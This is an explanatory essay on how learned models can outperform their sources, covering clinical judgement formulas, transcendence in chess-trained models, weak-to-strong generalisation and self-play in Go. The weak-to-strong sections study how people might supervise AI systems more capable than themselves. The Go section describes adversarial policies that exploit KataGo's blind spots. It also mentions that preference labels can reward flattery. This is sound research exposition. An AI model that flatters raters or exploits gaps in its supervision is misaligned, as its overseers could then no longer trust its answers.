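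A developer can try to get more correct answers from a model by changing the prompt. If the training data includes teachers' answer keys as well as students' homework, a page headed "Answer key" should lead the model to write the correct answers. Prompts helped GPT-3 in a similar way on questions about common myths. But no prompt removes a mistake that nobody has corrected in writing.

Prompts can also fail to draw out an ability that a model has. Suppose a developer asks a model that perfectly predicts today's text to continue a page headed "Proof by the greatest mathematician of the year 2300". People have written such headings only in fiction, so the most likely continuation is a present-day novelist's idea of a brilliant proof, even if the model could work out a real one.

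## How can an imitator outperform everyone it imitates?

A simplified copy of a person can leave out some of the mistakes that a perfect copy would repeat. Long before there were language models, psychologists fitted simple formulas to experts' judgements and found that the formulas usually predicted better than the experts did.

### Formulas that beat their experts

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had looked at 861 psychiatric patients' results on a personality questionnaire, with 11 scores per patient, and rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, the patient seemed. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted the ratings from the scores:

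rating ≈ w₁ · score₁ + w₂ · score₂ + … + w₁₁ · score₁₁

Each formula's weights came only from the psychologist's ratings, not from the patients' diagnoses. Even so, 25 of the 29 formulas matched the diagnoses better than the psychologists they copied. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's correlated 0.31. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the patients, 72% of the formulas still matched the diagnoses of the rest better than their psychologists did.

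A psychologist who is tired or distracted may rate the same scores differently on different days, while a formula always gives them the same rating. Researchers use the *lens model equation* to work out how much this matters:

accuracy of the judge = G · R_e · R_s + C · √(1 − R_e²) · √(1 − R_s²)

R_e is the accuracy of the best possible formula for the diagnoses, and G is the correlation between that formula's predictions and those of the formula fitted to the judge. R_s measures how consistently the judge follows the fitted formula. C measures knowledge that the judge has but a formula of this kind can't express, such as what an unusual combination of scores means.

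Goldberg's averages were G = 0.68, R_e = 0.46, R_s = 0.77 and C = 0.08. A formula's accuracy is G · R_e, or 0.31, because it always applies the same weights. The typical psychologist's inconsistency cuts this to 0.24, and the extra knowledge adds back about 0.05. The psychologists therefore lost more through inconsistency than they gained from knowing something their formulas missed.

Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient was more accurate than the typical formula, with a correlation of 0.35. Fitting a formula to the averaged ratings didn't help further (0.33), since averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. The best psychologist was still more accurate than the average, with a correlation of 0.39. The best single formula reached 0.43, though nobody could have identified it without knowing the diagnoses.

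None of these methods removes a mistake that the psychologists share. Goldberg quotes a warning from Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share misconceptions about what a piece of information is worth, a formula fitted to their judgements will reproduce them.

### How much expertise do the formulas capture?

A natural explanation is that each formula extracts the expert's knowledge and discards the noise. If so, weights taken from experts should predict better than weights chosen at random. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports a test of this. Dawes and Corrigan generated 10,000 formulas with random weights for each of five tasks, fixing only the direction of each weight so that, for example, higher marks always counted in a student's favour.

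The table gives the correlations with the true outcome. One task comes from Dawes's own 1971 study, in which an admissions committee had rated applicants to a graduate programme. The outcome was how the faculty rated them later.

| Task | Judges | Formulas fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
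| Students' grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The fitted formulas beat the judges in every task, but they clearly beat random weights only for the ellipses. Giving every piece of information equal weight worked better still. The committee's 0.19 is based on only 23 students, so that row is less certain than the others.

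Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing which facts to consider and bad at combining them. The formulas kept the useful part of the experts' knowledge, which was mostly a list of relevant facts and the direction in which each one counts. The experts' judgments of how much each fact matters added little.

Dawes knew of only one published exception, in which bank loan officers predicted which firms would go bankrupt. They were right about 74% of the firms, compared with 72% for formulas fitted to their judgements. When Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios, which had very uneven distributions, 72% of the formulas beat the loan officers they were modelled on.

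Later reviews support the general finding. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) averaged results from 259 tasks in 78 papers (the 2008 published version counts 249 tasks). Judges' predictions had an average correlation of 0.55 with the outcome, compared with an estimated 0.64 for formulas fitted to those predictions. The formulas' advantage was larger when the outcome was more predictable and when the judges were less consistent or less experienced.

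The 0.64 was calculated with the lens model equation, not by testing the formulas on new cases, which Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge is the only real test. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* adds that earlier reviews didn't properly correct for measurement error and other features of study design. The exact size of the advantage is therefore uncertain.

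Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, tested random weights on hiring data. Psychologists had rated 847 candidates for management jobs on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given each an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel replaced the overall rating with a randomly weighted sum of the seven ratings, using the same weights for every candidate. Across 10,000 sets of weights, these sums reliably predicted supervisors' later ratings of job performance better than the psychologists' overall ratings did.

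They also tried drawing new random weights for every candidate, which makes the totals inconsistent as well as arbitrary. In two of the three datasets, the psychologists' accuracy was within the range this produced, so the psychologists' way of combining the ratings seems to have added little or nothing. The psychologists still supplied the ratings of the seven qualities, so the random sums depended on their judgement.

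### Sampling and voting

A language model's training also combines many people's judgements, but whether their random errors reach its answers depends on how it chooses an answer. Zhang and colleagues analysed this in *Transcendence*. They imagine k experts and a large set of questions, with a randomly chosen expert answering each one. A model trained on these answers shows transcendence if its average score on a test is higher than that of the best expert:

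R(model) > max(R(f₁), …, R(f_k))

Here f₁ to f_k are the experts, each represented by the probabilities of the answers they would give, and R is the average score. With unlimited data, the model that minimises cross-entropy gives each answer y to question x the average of the experts' probabilities:

f̄(y | x) = (f₁(y | x) + … + f_k(y | x)) / k

If the model samples its answers from these probabilities, which is sampling at a temperature of 1, its score is the average of the experts' scores:

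R(f̄) = (R(f₁) + … + R(f_k)) / k

An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so the model can't beat the best expert. A larger model wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes unlimited data and a perfect learner.

If a model assigns probability p to an answer, sampling at temperature τ produces that answer with probability proportional to p^(1/τ). Lowering the temperature therefore favors the model's most likely answer, and as τ approaches zero, the probability of giving that answer approaches 1. In this setting, the most likely answer is the one with the most support among the experts, so sampling at a low enough temperature amounts to taking a vote among them. Zhang and colleagues prove that some low temperature produces transcendence if and only if this vote would beat the best expert.

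For example, suppose three specialists answer multiple-choice questions with four options. A third of the questions are about medicine, a third about law and a third about music. Each specialist knows every answer in one of these fields and guesses in the other two, so each scores

1/3 × 100% + 2/3 × 25% = 50%

On a medical question, the doctor always gives the right answer and the other two each have a 25% chance of picking it. The model therefore gives the right answer a probability of (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) / 3, or 1/2, and each wrong answer 1/6. The probabilities are the same for law and music questions, so a model that samples from them also scores 50%. It scores 75% at a temperature of 0.5, 96% at 0.25, and 100% if it always gives the most likely answer.

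Transcendence is possible with only one expert. Suppose an annotator recognises every mushroom but ticks a random box one time in five. A model that always gives the most likely label won't reproduce the random ticks. Goldberg's formulas outperformed individual psychologists for much the same reason, although they also reproduced some of the psychologists' mistakes.

The assumption of unlimited data matters more when each specialist knows less. With three specialists, the right answer leads each wrong one by 33 percentage points. With 100 specialists who each know 1% of the questions and guess on the rest, the right answer would have a probability of 25.75% and each wrong answer 24.75%. A perfect learner would still score 100%, but telling those probabilities apart takes roughly a thousand times as many answers as with three specialists.

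### The chess experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a free chess website. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. The models received each game as plain text, with the moves and the result but no ratings. They were not given the board positions or the rules.

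Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program that can play at reduced strength. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The first model was therefore about 500 points above the strongest players in its training data, and by the standard Elo formula, a player with that lead scores about 95% of the points in a match. The model trained on players up to 1500 did not exceed that rating.

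The researchers favour the explanation that weak players often find reasonable moves but occasionally blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways. They used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move in 100 games played by the model capped at 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised this chance by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. The gain was small for most moves but exceeded 5 points in some positions, as expected if a lower temperature mainly prevents blunders. The model also chose Stockfish's top-ranked move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

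However, a model can't just count votes in most positions, because nearly every position after about the sixteenth move occurs only once in the data. The model has to pool the choices of players in similar positions, just as a classifier pools labels across similar photographs. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that it does. They had not trained the model to judge which side was winning, but its internal activity grouped positions partly on that basis.

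The researchers attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity. A player rated 1000 may play roughly like one rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000 may not be just random mistakes. If stronger players tend to make the same mistakes, a vote among them keeps those mistakes. To check this, they measured how widely players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times, and found the most variation in the data capped at 1000 and the least in the data capped at 1500.

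This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. Players might choose more similar moves because they have learned which moves are good or because they share the same misconceptions, and the measure can't distinguish these. It also leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat. With only three models, a simpler explanation is also possible, which is that a network of this size that isn't shown the board may have trouble getting much beyond 1500 whatever games it learns from. Training the same network on the games of much stronger players would help distinguish these explanations.

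In a simulation where they controlled diversity, Zhang and colleagues had five experts label data using differently distorted versions of the same correct rule. A model trained on the labels beat the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. They also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, but they didn't compare the models with the people who had written their training text.

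### When most people are wrong

Voting failed on the lookalike mushroom because most annotators had the same wrong belief about it. But a vote can succeed even when most people are wrong, if they are wrong in different ways.

Abreu and colleagues demonstrated this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They built an imaginary world with about 25,000 people, places and other things, connected by 54,500 facts, such as where someone died or who governs a town. Because all the names were invented, the language model GPT-2 could not have learned the facts in pretraining. They then simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest, such as that someone had died in a different town. They had the experts write short paragraphs, fine-tuned GPT-2 on those paragraphs, and tested it by having it fill in the missing end of each fact.

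With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, GPT-2 got more than 80% right when it always gave its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, it scored close to the experts' 20%. On a typical question, about 20 experts give the right answer, while the other 80 give many different wrong ones. The right answer is therefore the most common, even though far fewer than half of the experts give it. If there were only two possible answers, all 80 would give the same wrong one, and the most common answer would be wrong.

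Abreu and colleagues call this form of transcendence *denoising*. It requires experts whose errors are independent, but people often share misconceptions. A second form, *selection*, can work even when they do, if the people who know a subject write about it more than those who don't.

For example, suppose that the three specialists no longer guess outside their own field but all believe the same wrong answer. Each now scores 33%. If they write equally often about every field, the wrong answer to each question appears twice as often as the right one, and a model that always gives the most likely answer scores zero. The table shows what happens when each specialist writes less often about each of the other two fields than about their own.

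| Writing about each other field, compared with own field | Each specialist's score | Model that samples at temperature 1 | Model that gives the most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| 80% as often | 33% | 38% | 0% |
| 40% as often | 33% | 56% | 100% |

The model's most likely answer is correct if the specialists write about each of the other fields less than half as often as they write about their own. If they write about other fields more often than that, lowering the temperature makes the model worse than any of the specialists it learned from, because it then always gives a popular misconception as its answer.

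Sampling at temperature 1 beats every specialist in the last two rows, which doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' proof. The proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question, and Zhang and colleagues point out that transcendence may be possible without this assumption. Abreu and colleagues worked out the condition for two experts, a and b. If r is an expert's expected score on a question and g is the share of the answers to it that come from that expert, sampling can beat both experts only if

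average of (r_a − r_b) · (g_a − g_b) > 0

In other words, the expert who is better on a question must also tend to be the one who writes more about it.

In the experiment on selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 subjects and gave each expert different knowledge of each subject. With enough experts, GPT-2 answered nearly every question correctly, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. Accuracy rose as the experts kept more closely to what they knew.

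These conditions were favourable, since even the least disciplined experts in the experiment were five times as likely to write down a fact from a subject they knew perfectly as one from a subject they knew nothing about. The simulation also appears to have drawn each expert's false beliefs separately, as in the denoising experiment. If so, it didn't test the harder case in which most outsiders hold the same false belief.

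People who know a subject don't always write the most about it on the web, as with the superstition that breaking a mirror brings bad luck. Selection for knowledgeable writers probably works better in subjects such as cryptography, which few people write about unless they have studied it.

### Answers that no expert knew

Abreu and colleagues describe a third form, *generalisation*, in which the model answers a question that none of the experts could, whereas in denoising and selection at least one expert already knows the right answer.

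In their imaginary world, for example, Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and Morrathis Voidstrider is the head of government there. Suppose one expert knows only the first fact and another knows only the second. Neither can say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died, but a model trained on both experts' writing might combine the two facts.

Abreu and colleagues tested this with a larger model, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They trained it on the experts' paragraphs and on 80,000 examples that each combined two facts known to the same expert. They then asked it questions that required combining facts from different experts. The model could recall nearly all the individual facts, but it answered only 34% of these questions correctly. Guessing the most common answer of the right type, such as the most frequently mentioned person, would have scored about 20%.

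Their explanation of how generalisation could arise depends on simplicity. The model can memorise every combined fact separately, or it can store the single facts and learn one rule for joining them. The second solution is simpler if

number of combined facts in training > number of single facts + cost of the joining rule

A learner that favors the simplest solution would then pick up the rule, and could apply it to facts from different experts. More training examples helped, as this predicts. The experiment had 80,000 combined facts and at most about 54,500 single ones, so the condition held unless the joining rule is very complex. But the model still got about two thirds of the questions wrong. Real training seems to favor the simplest solution only weakly, or the model had trouble carrying out both steps internally.

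Changing how the model answered helped more than changing its data. Adding reworded versions of the single facts raised accuracy only from 34% to 37%, while training the model to write down the intermediate step (here, Galadron Abyss) before the final answer raised it to over 60%. Each step is then a question that one of the experts could answer, so the model can generalise by performing selection twice.

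This matters for chatbots, which often work through a problem in writing before answering. A model with access to what a pharmacist and a kidney specialist have written might connect a drug's side effect to a symptom that neither had linked to it. The connection would still follow from facts already in the data, so errors in those facts would carry over, and combining more facts adds more chances to be wrong. If 10% of facts are false and the errors are independent, about 19% of two-fact chains contain at least one false fact.

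Abreu and colleagues say that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills. Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors, as their chess models do, is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't. A model can beat all the players rated 1000 by avoiding their blunders, even if it only plays moves that at least one of them would have considered.

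## Can a strong learner outgrow a weak teacher?

Suppose a beginner sorts a hundred photographs of mushrooms into two piles, makes twenty mistakes, and shows the piles to a mycologist without explaining them. The mycologist would probably guess that one pile is meant to be edible and the other poisonous, and would then sort new photographs better than the beginner. The improvement comes from what the mycologist already knew, since there is only one teacher and so no other opinions to average.

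A pretrained model might use a person's labels in the same way, as a hint about which task to do rather than as answers to copy. When a capable model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels becomes more accurate than the supervisor, researchers call it *weak-to-strong generalisation*.

### A small model labels and a large one learns

To study how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the person with a small language model. They fine-tuned the small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. They also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on true labels, to find the best result it could reach. Their measure of success is

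performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the large model reaches 90% when trained on true labels. A student that learns from the teacher's labels and scores 75% has recovered half the gap. A student that copies every one of the teacher's answers recovers none of it, and one that scores 57% has recovered −10%. Any positive figure means that the student beats its teacher, and 100% means that it matches a student trained on error-free data.

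The models were base models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. The table shows how much of the gap the students recovered.

| Task | Plain training on the teacher's labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
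| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest teachers, up to 40% or more when teacher and student were close in size | a chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | about 10%, almost never over 20% | first training the student to predict the text of the replies |

The last task is the closest to RLHF, and it had the worst results. Its "true" labels were also people's preferences, taken from the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models. A student that recovered the whole gap would therefore predict human choices as well as an ordinary reward model does, including any choices that reflect a shared taste for flattery.

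The students did copy some mistakes, agreeing with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training examples. Stopping at peak accuracy would have recovered about 15 more points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires true labels. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student trained the plain way should imitate its teacher perfectly and recover none of the gap.

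Their most successful remedy adds a term to the loss that strengthens the student's confidence in its predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer errors. It slightly worsened smaller students' results, because they had less knowledge to rely on. It would presumably also reinforce any misconception the student picked up in pretraining.

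### Which errors does the student drop?

Suppose a teacher estimates the weights of parcels, and the true weight depends only on size. The teacher guesses 1 kilo too high for large parcels and 1 kilo too low for small ones, then adds 2 kilos if the parcel is red and subtracts 2 if it is blue. If half the parcels are large, half are red, and size and colour are unrelated, the teacher's average squared error is 1² + 2² = 5.

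Suppose a student trained on these labels can use a parcel's size but can't detect its colour. Among large parcels, the colour mistake raises half the labels by 2 kilos and lowers the other half by 2 kilos, so the student learns the value in the middle. It reproduces the size mistake but not the colour mistake, which leaves a squared error of 1.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a general version of this:

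student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

Errors here are average squared errors, and the *misfit* is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the teacher's. In the parcel example, the misfit is 4, and the student's error is exactly 5 − 4 = 1.

The proof can be pictured as a right-angled triangle. Every rule that the student could learn is a point on a floor, and the true rule is one of them. The teacher's rule is a lamp above the floor, because it includes mistakes that the student can't represent. Training on the teacher's labels takes the student to the nearest point on the floor, directly below the lamp. The lamp, that point and the true rule are the corners of the triangle. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the lamp to the true rule (the teacher's error) equals the squared height of the lamp (the misfit) plus the squared distance along the floor from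 the student to the true rule (the student's error).

The theorem also covers a floor with edges, as long as it is *convex*, meaning that a blend of any two rules the student could learn is another rule it could learn. The nearest point may then be on an edge, where the angle can be wider than a right angle, which can make the gain larger than the misfit. The convexity condition holds when a developer freezes a pretrained model and trains only a final linear layer. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with cross-entropy. It also relaxes the convexity condition by considering blends of several strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

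The theorem gives "strong" an odd meaning, in which a good student is one whose pretraining makes the truth easy to express and the teacher's mistakes hard to express. The student dropped the colour mistake only because it couldn't detect colour. A more flexible student that used both size and colour would copy both mistakes, so it would have no misfit and gain nothing.

Disagreement with the teacher isn't a good sign in itself. When Charikar and colleagues had the better model teach the worse one in a simulation, the student's disagreement with its teacher matched the accuracy it lost. The theorem doesn't apply there, because the student couldn't represent the true function.

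They also tested the idea on predicting properties of molecules, using a well-trained model as the student and much smaller ones as teachers. On one dataset, they compared eight students with different teachers and picked the one with the lowest value of teacher's error minus misfit, which turned out to be the most accurate. But the students' errors, which ranged from 1.07 to 1.24, were all higher than their own values of teacher's error minus misfit, by 0.04 to 0.17. The theorem's strict limit therefore didn't hold, as can happen when data is finite and the student can't represent the truth exactly.

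Large neural networks can usually fit their teachers' mistakes if they train for long enough, so the order in which they learn things also matters. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses this in an idealised image classifier. To use their illustration, suppose the teacher can recognise a dog by its face but not by its tail, and guesses when no face is visible. Many photographs show both, and the teacher labels those correctly. The student can learn from those photographs what a dog's tail looks like, and then recognise a dog by its tail alone.

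Oh and colleagues proved that, with plenty of data, the student can become almost perfect while still disagreeing with many of its training labels. In their experiments, training the student until it fitted every label raised its error back to about the teacher's level. With less data, memorising the wrong labels can be harmless or harmful, depending on the number of examples.

This works because the teacher's labels on tail-only photographs are effectively random, so they contain no wrong pattern for the student to learn. If the teacher called every such photograph a cat, the student could learn to do the same.

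### The most accurate teacher may not be the best one

Suppose a second parcel teacher is off by 2 kilos because of size and 1 kilo because of colour. The average squared error is again 5, but the student inherits 4 of it. Li and Cai give an example in which two sets of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

The parcel example gives the same numbers if a parcel's true weight also depends on something the student can't detect, such as the contents. This adds 2 to the student's error regardless of the labels.

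| Teacher | Error due to size | Error due to colour | Teacher's total | Student's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 + 2 = 6 |

The second student is worse than its teacher because it loses 2 by not detecting the contents and gains only 1 by dropping the colour mistake.

A less accurate teacher can be the better choice. If one teacher's only mistake is 3 kilos for colour and another's is 1 kilo for size, their squared errors are 9 and 1, but the student inherits all of the size error and none of the colour error. A developer who weighted these teachers by accuracy would rely mostly on the one that is worse for the student.

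Unlabelled data can't show whether a student will beat its teacher, for much the same reason that agreement among annotators can't reveal a mistake they share. Li and Cai construct two possible worlds in which each of two teachers gives the same labels, and only the true labels differ. A student trained on the first teacher's labels beats that teacher in one world and does worse than it in the other. The best mixture of the two teachers is five parts of the first to three of the second in one world, and the reverse in the other. Without true labels, no method for predicting whether the student will beat its teacher can be right more than half the time in both worlds.

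A few true labels go a long way, because they don't have to teach the task. The developer can train a candidate student on each teacher's labels and use the true ones only to decide how to combine the candidates. With m teachers and n true labels, the extra error from combining them imperfectly is at most proportional to

(m − 1) / n

Combining ten teachers may therefore take nine times as many true labels as combining two, but a more complicated internal representation in the student doesn't increase the number needed. If true labels are scarce and the task is complicated, this method can beat training on the true labels alone. The advantage disappears as true labels accumulate, because even the best combination of candidates usually contains some error. Randomly chosen true labels can also miss rare cases where the teachers are wrong.

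These results apply to squared error and to students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, and Li and Cai tested them only on simulated data. Burns and colleagues found related evidence in language models by training a linear classifier on true labels to predict the answer from a large model's internal activity. The classifier was right 72% of the time on the base model and 78% after they fine-tuned the model on a weak teacher's labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%. The weak labels apparently made the right answers easier to find inside the model. The comparison doesn't show how few true labels would be enough.

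### Students that do worse than their teachers

Burns and colleagues had each teacher label the same kind of examples it had been trained on. Human experts often have to judge less familiar cases, as when a radiologist reads scans from a new machine. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, imitated this by training a teacher on ordinary photographs and having it label images that each had one of 19 types of corruption. The student did better than its teacher with ordinary photographs but worse with 11 of the 19 types of corruption.

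A likely reason is that unfamiliar data makes the teacher's mistakes more consistent. If a teacher calls most blurred animals "cat", for example, the student can learn to label blurred animals the same way.

Jeon and colleagues propose a remedy called RAVEN, which uses several teachers that differ in their random starting points. The student trains first on only the examples where all the teachers agree, then on all the examples. During this second stage, RAVEN alternates between updating the student and updating the weight given to each teacher's labels. They report that on unfamiliar data, RAVEN improved on the best alternative by 55% for classifying images, 57% for classifying text and 33% for learning preferences. It usually gave the most accurate teacher the highest weight, although it used no information about the teachers' accuracy.

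RAVEN can work despite the proof that no method can always tell from unlabelled data which teacher to trust. It probably works when pretraining has made the correct labels easier for the student to fit than the incorrect ones. If all the teachers called blurred animals cats, the first stage would train the student on those mistakes.

### Keeping only the labels that look right

Another approach is to discard the teacher's doubtful labels. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network to predict whether a teacher model's answer is correct from the model's internal activity as it finishes the answer. The network needs examples with known answers, but they can come from a different dataset. For general knowledge, the paper trains the network on one multiple-choice test and uses it to select labels on five others. With a teacher that got 53% of the test questions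 right, 98% of the selected labels were correct.

The table compares students trained on randomly chosen labels from the teacher, on selected labels, and on true labels.

| Task, teacher and student | Teacher | Student before training | Random labels | Selected labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo 2 1B and 13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| General knowledge, Qwen3 0.6B and 14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
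| Mathematics, Qwen3 1.7B and 8B | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |

In six of the eight general-knowledge comparisons, selected labels did at least as well as true ones, within the limits of a statistical test. Their advantage over random labels was large for OLMo 2 13B but small for the two Qwen students in the table. The network became less reliable when the researchers moved it to a different kind of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess.

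All three students were far better than their teachers before learning anything from them. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure improvement from the untrained student's performance, rather than the teacher's, as a share of the improvement possible. By this measure, OLMo 2 13B recovered 12% with random labels and 96% with selected ones. Burns and colleagues' formula would give 83% and 99%, but it would also give the untrained student 81%. A high figure on that formula can therefore mostly reflect what the student could already do.

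When nobody can inspect the teacher's internal activity, a developer can select labels by how far several judges agree on them. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) does this for steps of reasoning about how switching off one gene affects another, because having biologists check every step would cost too much. Several automatic judges mark each step as correct or incorrect, and the method measures how far they agree about that step and about the 20 steps most similar to it. The paper reports competitive results with fewer labelled steps. But if all the judges made the same mistake on a whole family of similar steps, the wrong labels would count as reliable on both measures.

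### Do small models make mistakes as people do?

Most of these experiments use a small model in place of a person. Burns and colleagues give two reasons why this may make the results look too good, one of which is that human errors may be easier to imitate than a small model's errors. A large language model's training data includes an enormous amount of text by people with misconceptions, but probably nothing that shows how a particular small model mislabels film reviews.

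The mycologist faces a similar ambiguity. If every photograph of the poisonous lookalike is in the edible pile, the piles might show which mushrooms are edible, with some mistakes, or which ones a beginner would eat. The second reading fits the photographs better, and a student that has learned from human writing to predict what beginners would do could adopt it.

In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones. This is encouraging but may not carry over to human teachers. In the 2021 tests on popular myths, larger models repeated more human falsehoods, although later models reversed that trend. In early experiments with artificial errors, Burns and colleagues found that students improved more on their teachers when the errors were hard to imitate, and that the confidence term could help even when the errors were easy to imitate.

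Burns and colleagues also worry that the student may have seen the skill in pretraining. The web is full of simple science questions with correct answers, so a weak teacher only has to indicate which skill to use. A system more capable than people might have abilities that appear in no human text, and those could be harder to bring out. As one piece of evidence against this worry, they report that an image model pretrained without category labels became much more accurate than AlexNet, the older classifier that taught it.

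A more practical limitation is that trust functions depend on the teacher's internal activity, which a developer can't record when the teacher is a human rater. The rater's response time or confidence might be a substitute, but someone with a firm misconception may answer quickly and confidently.

Some of the human data described earlier fits the theory. Goldberg's formulas beat most of the psychologists they were modeled on because the formulas were too simple to reproduce the psychologists' changes of mind from one day to the next. The toxicity classifiers kept the annotators' bias against African American English because dialect is easy to detect from the words of a tweet.

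A large language model can detect nearly any pattern that people can, and many that they can't, so it is unlikely to avoid a shared human misconception because it can't represent one. It is more likely to avoid the misconception if pretraining has made the truth easier to learn from the labels, and if training stops before the model learns the misconception too. The experiments with model teachers show that this often happens with a small model's mistakes, but they are much weaker evidence about people's mistakes.

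Burns and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest models. Researchers could then see whether a model treats a child's mistakes as noise or as part of the task. They would still have to choose questions that adults can answer, because they need true labels to calculate how much of the gap the model has recovered.

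## What changes when the signal comes from outcomes instead of people?

Labels from a weak teacher help a strong model mostly when the model has already learned much of the answer in pretraining. A Go program can learn without a teacher because it can play a game to the end and check who won.

### Go without human games

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained its first strong Go program, AlphaGo, partly on human games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how one network learned to predict strong players' moves from about 30 million positions on an online Go server, then improved by playing earlier versions of itself. A second network learned from self-play to estimate who would win from a given position. A search program used both networks to look ahead. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's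 best players, by four games to one.

Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, gave a single network the rules and random starting parameters. Before each move, a search of 1,600 simulations looked ahead and usually found a better move than the network's first guess. After each game, training adjusted the network to reduce

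(z − v)² − sum over moves of π(move) · log p(move)

plus a small penalty on large parameters. Here z is the result of the game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the result the network had forecast, p is the network's probability for each move, and π is the probability the search gave it. The second term is the same cross-entropy that trains a system to imitate people, but the moves to imitate came from the program's own search. As the network learned to find those moves at once, the next search started from better guesses.

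After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. It had rediscovered many standard human opening sequences and dropped some of them for new ones.

The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, and at first it played better too, but the self-taught network was beating it within 24 hours of training. The network that predicted people better ended up playing worse because it had also learned their mistakes. The small size of the human dataset, only about 160,000 games, may also explain some of the difference.

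Self-play also has blind spots, because it tests a program only in positions that its own play leads to. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that learned in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, mostly by luring it into losing a large group of stones, and human players learned to do the same. KataGo's practice games had not exposed this weakness because its opponents were copies of itself that shared it.

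### Automatic checks for language models

Math problems with known answers and programming tasks with unit tests can give a language model a training signal based on outcomes, as the result of a game does in Go. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the usual verifiable reward as 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise.

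In a widely used algorithm called GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt gets a score relative to the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. Nobody has to read the model's working or show it how to solve the problem.

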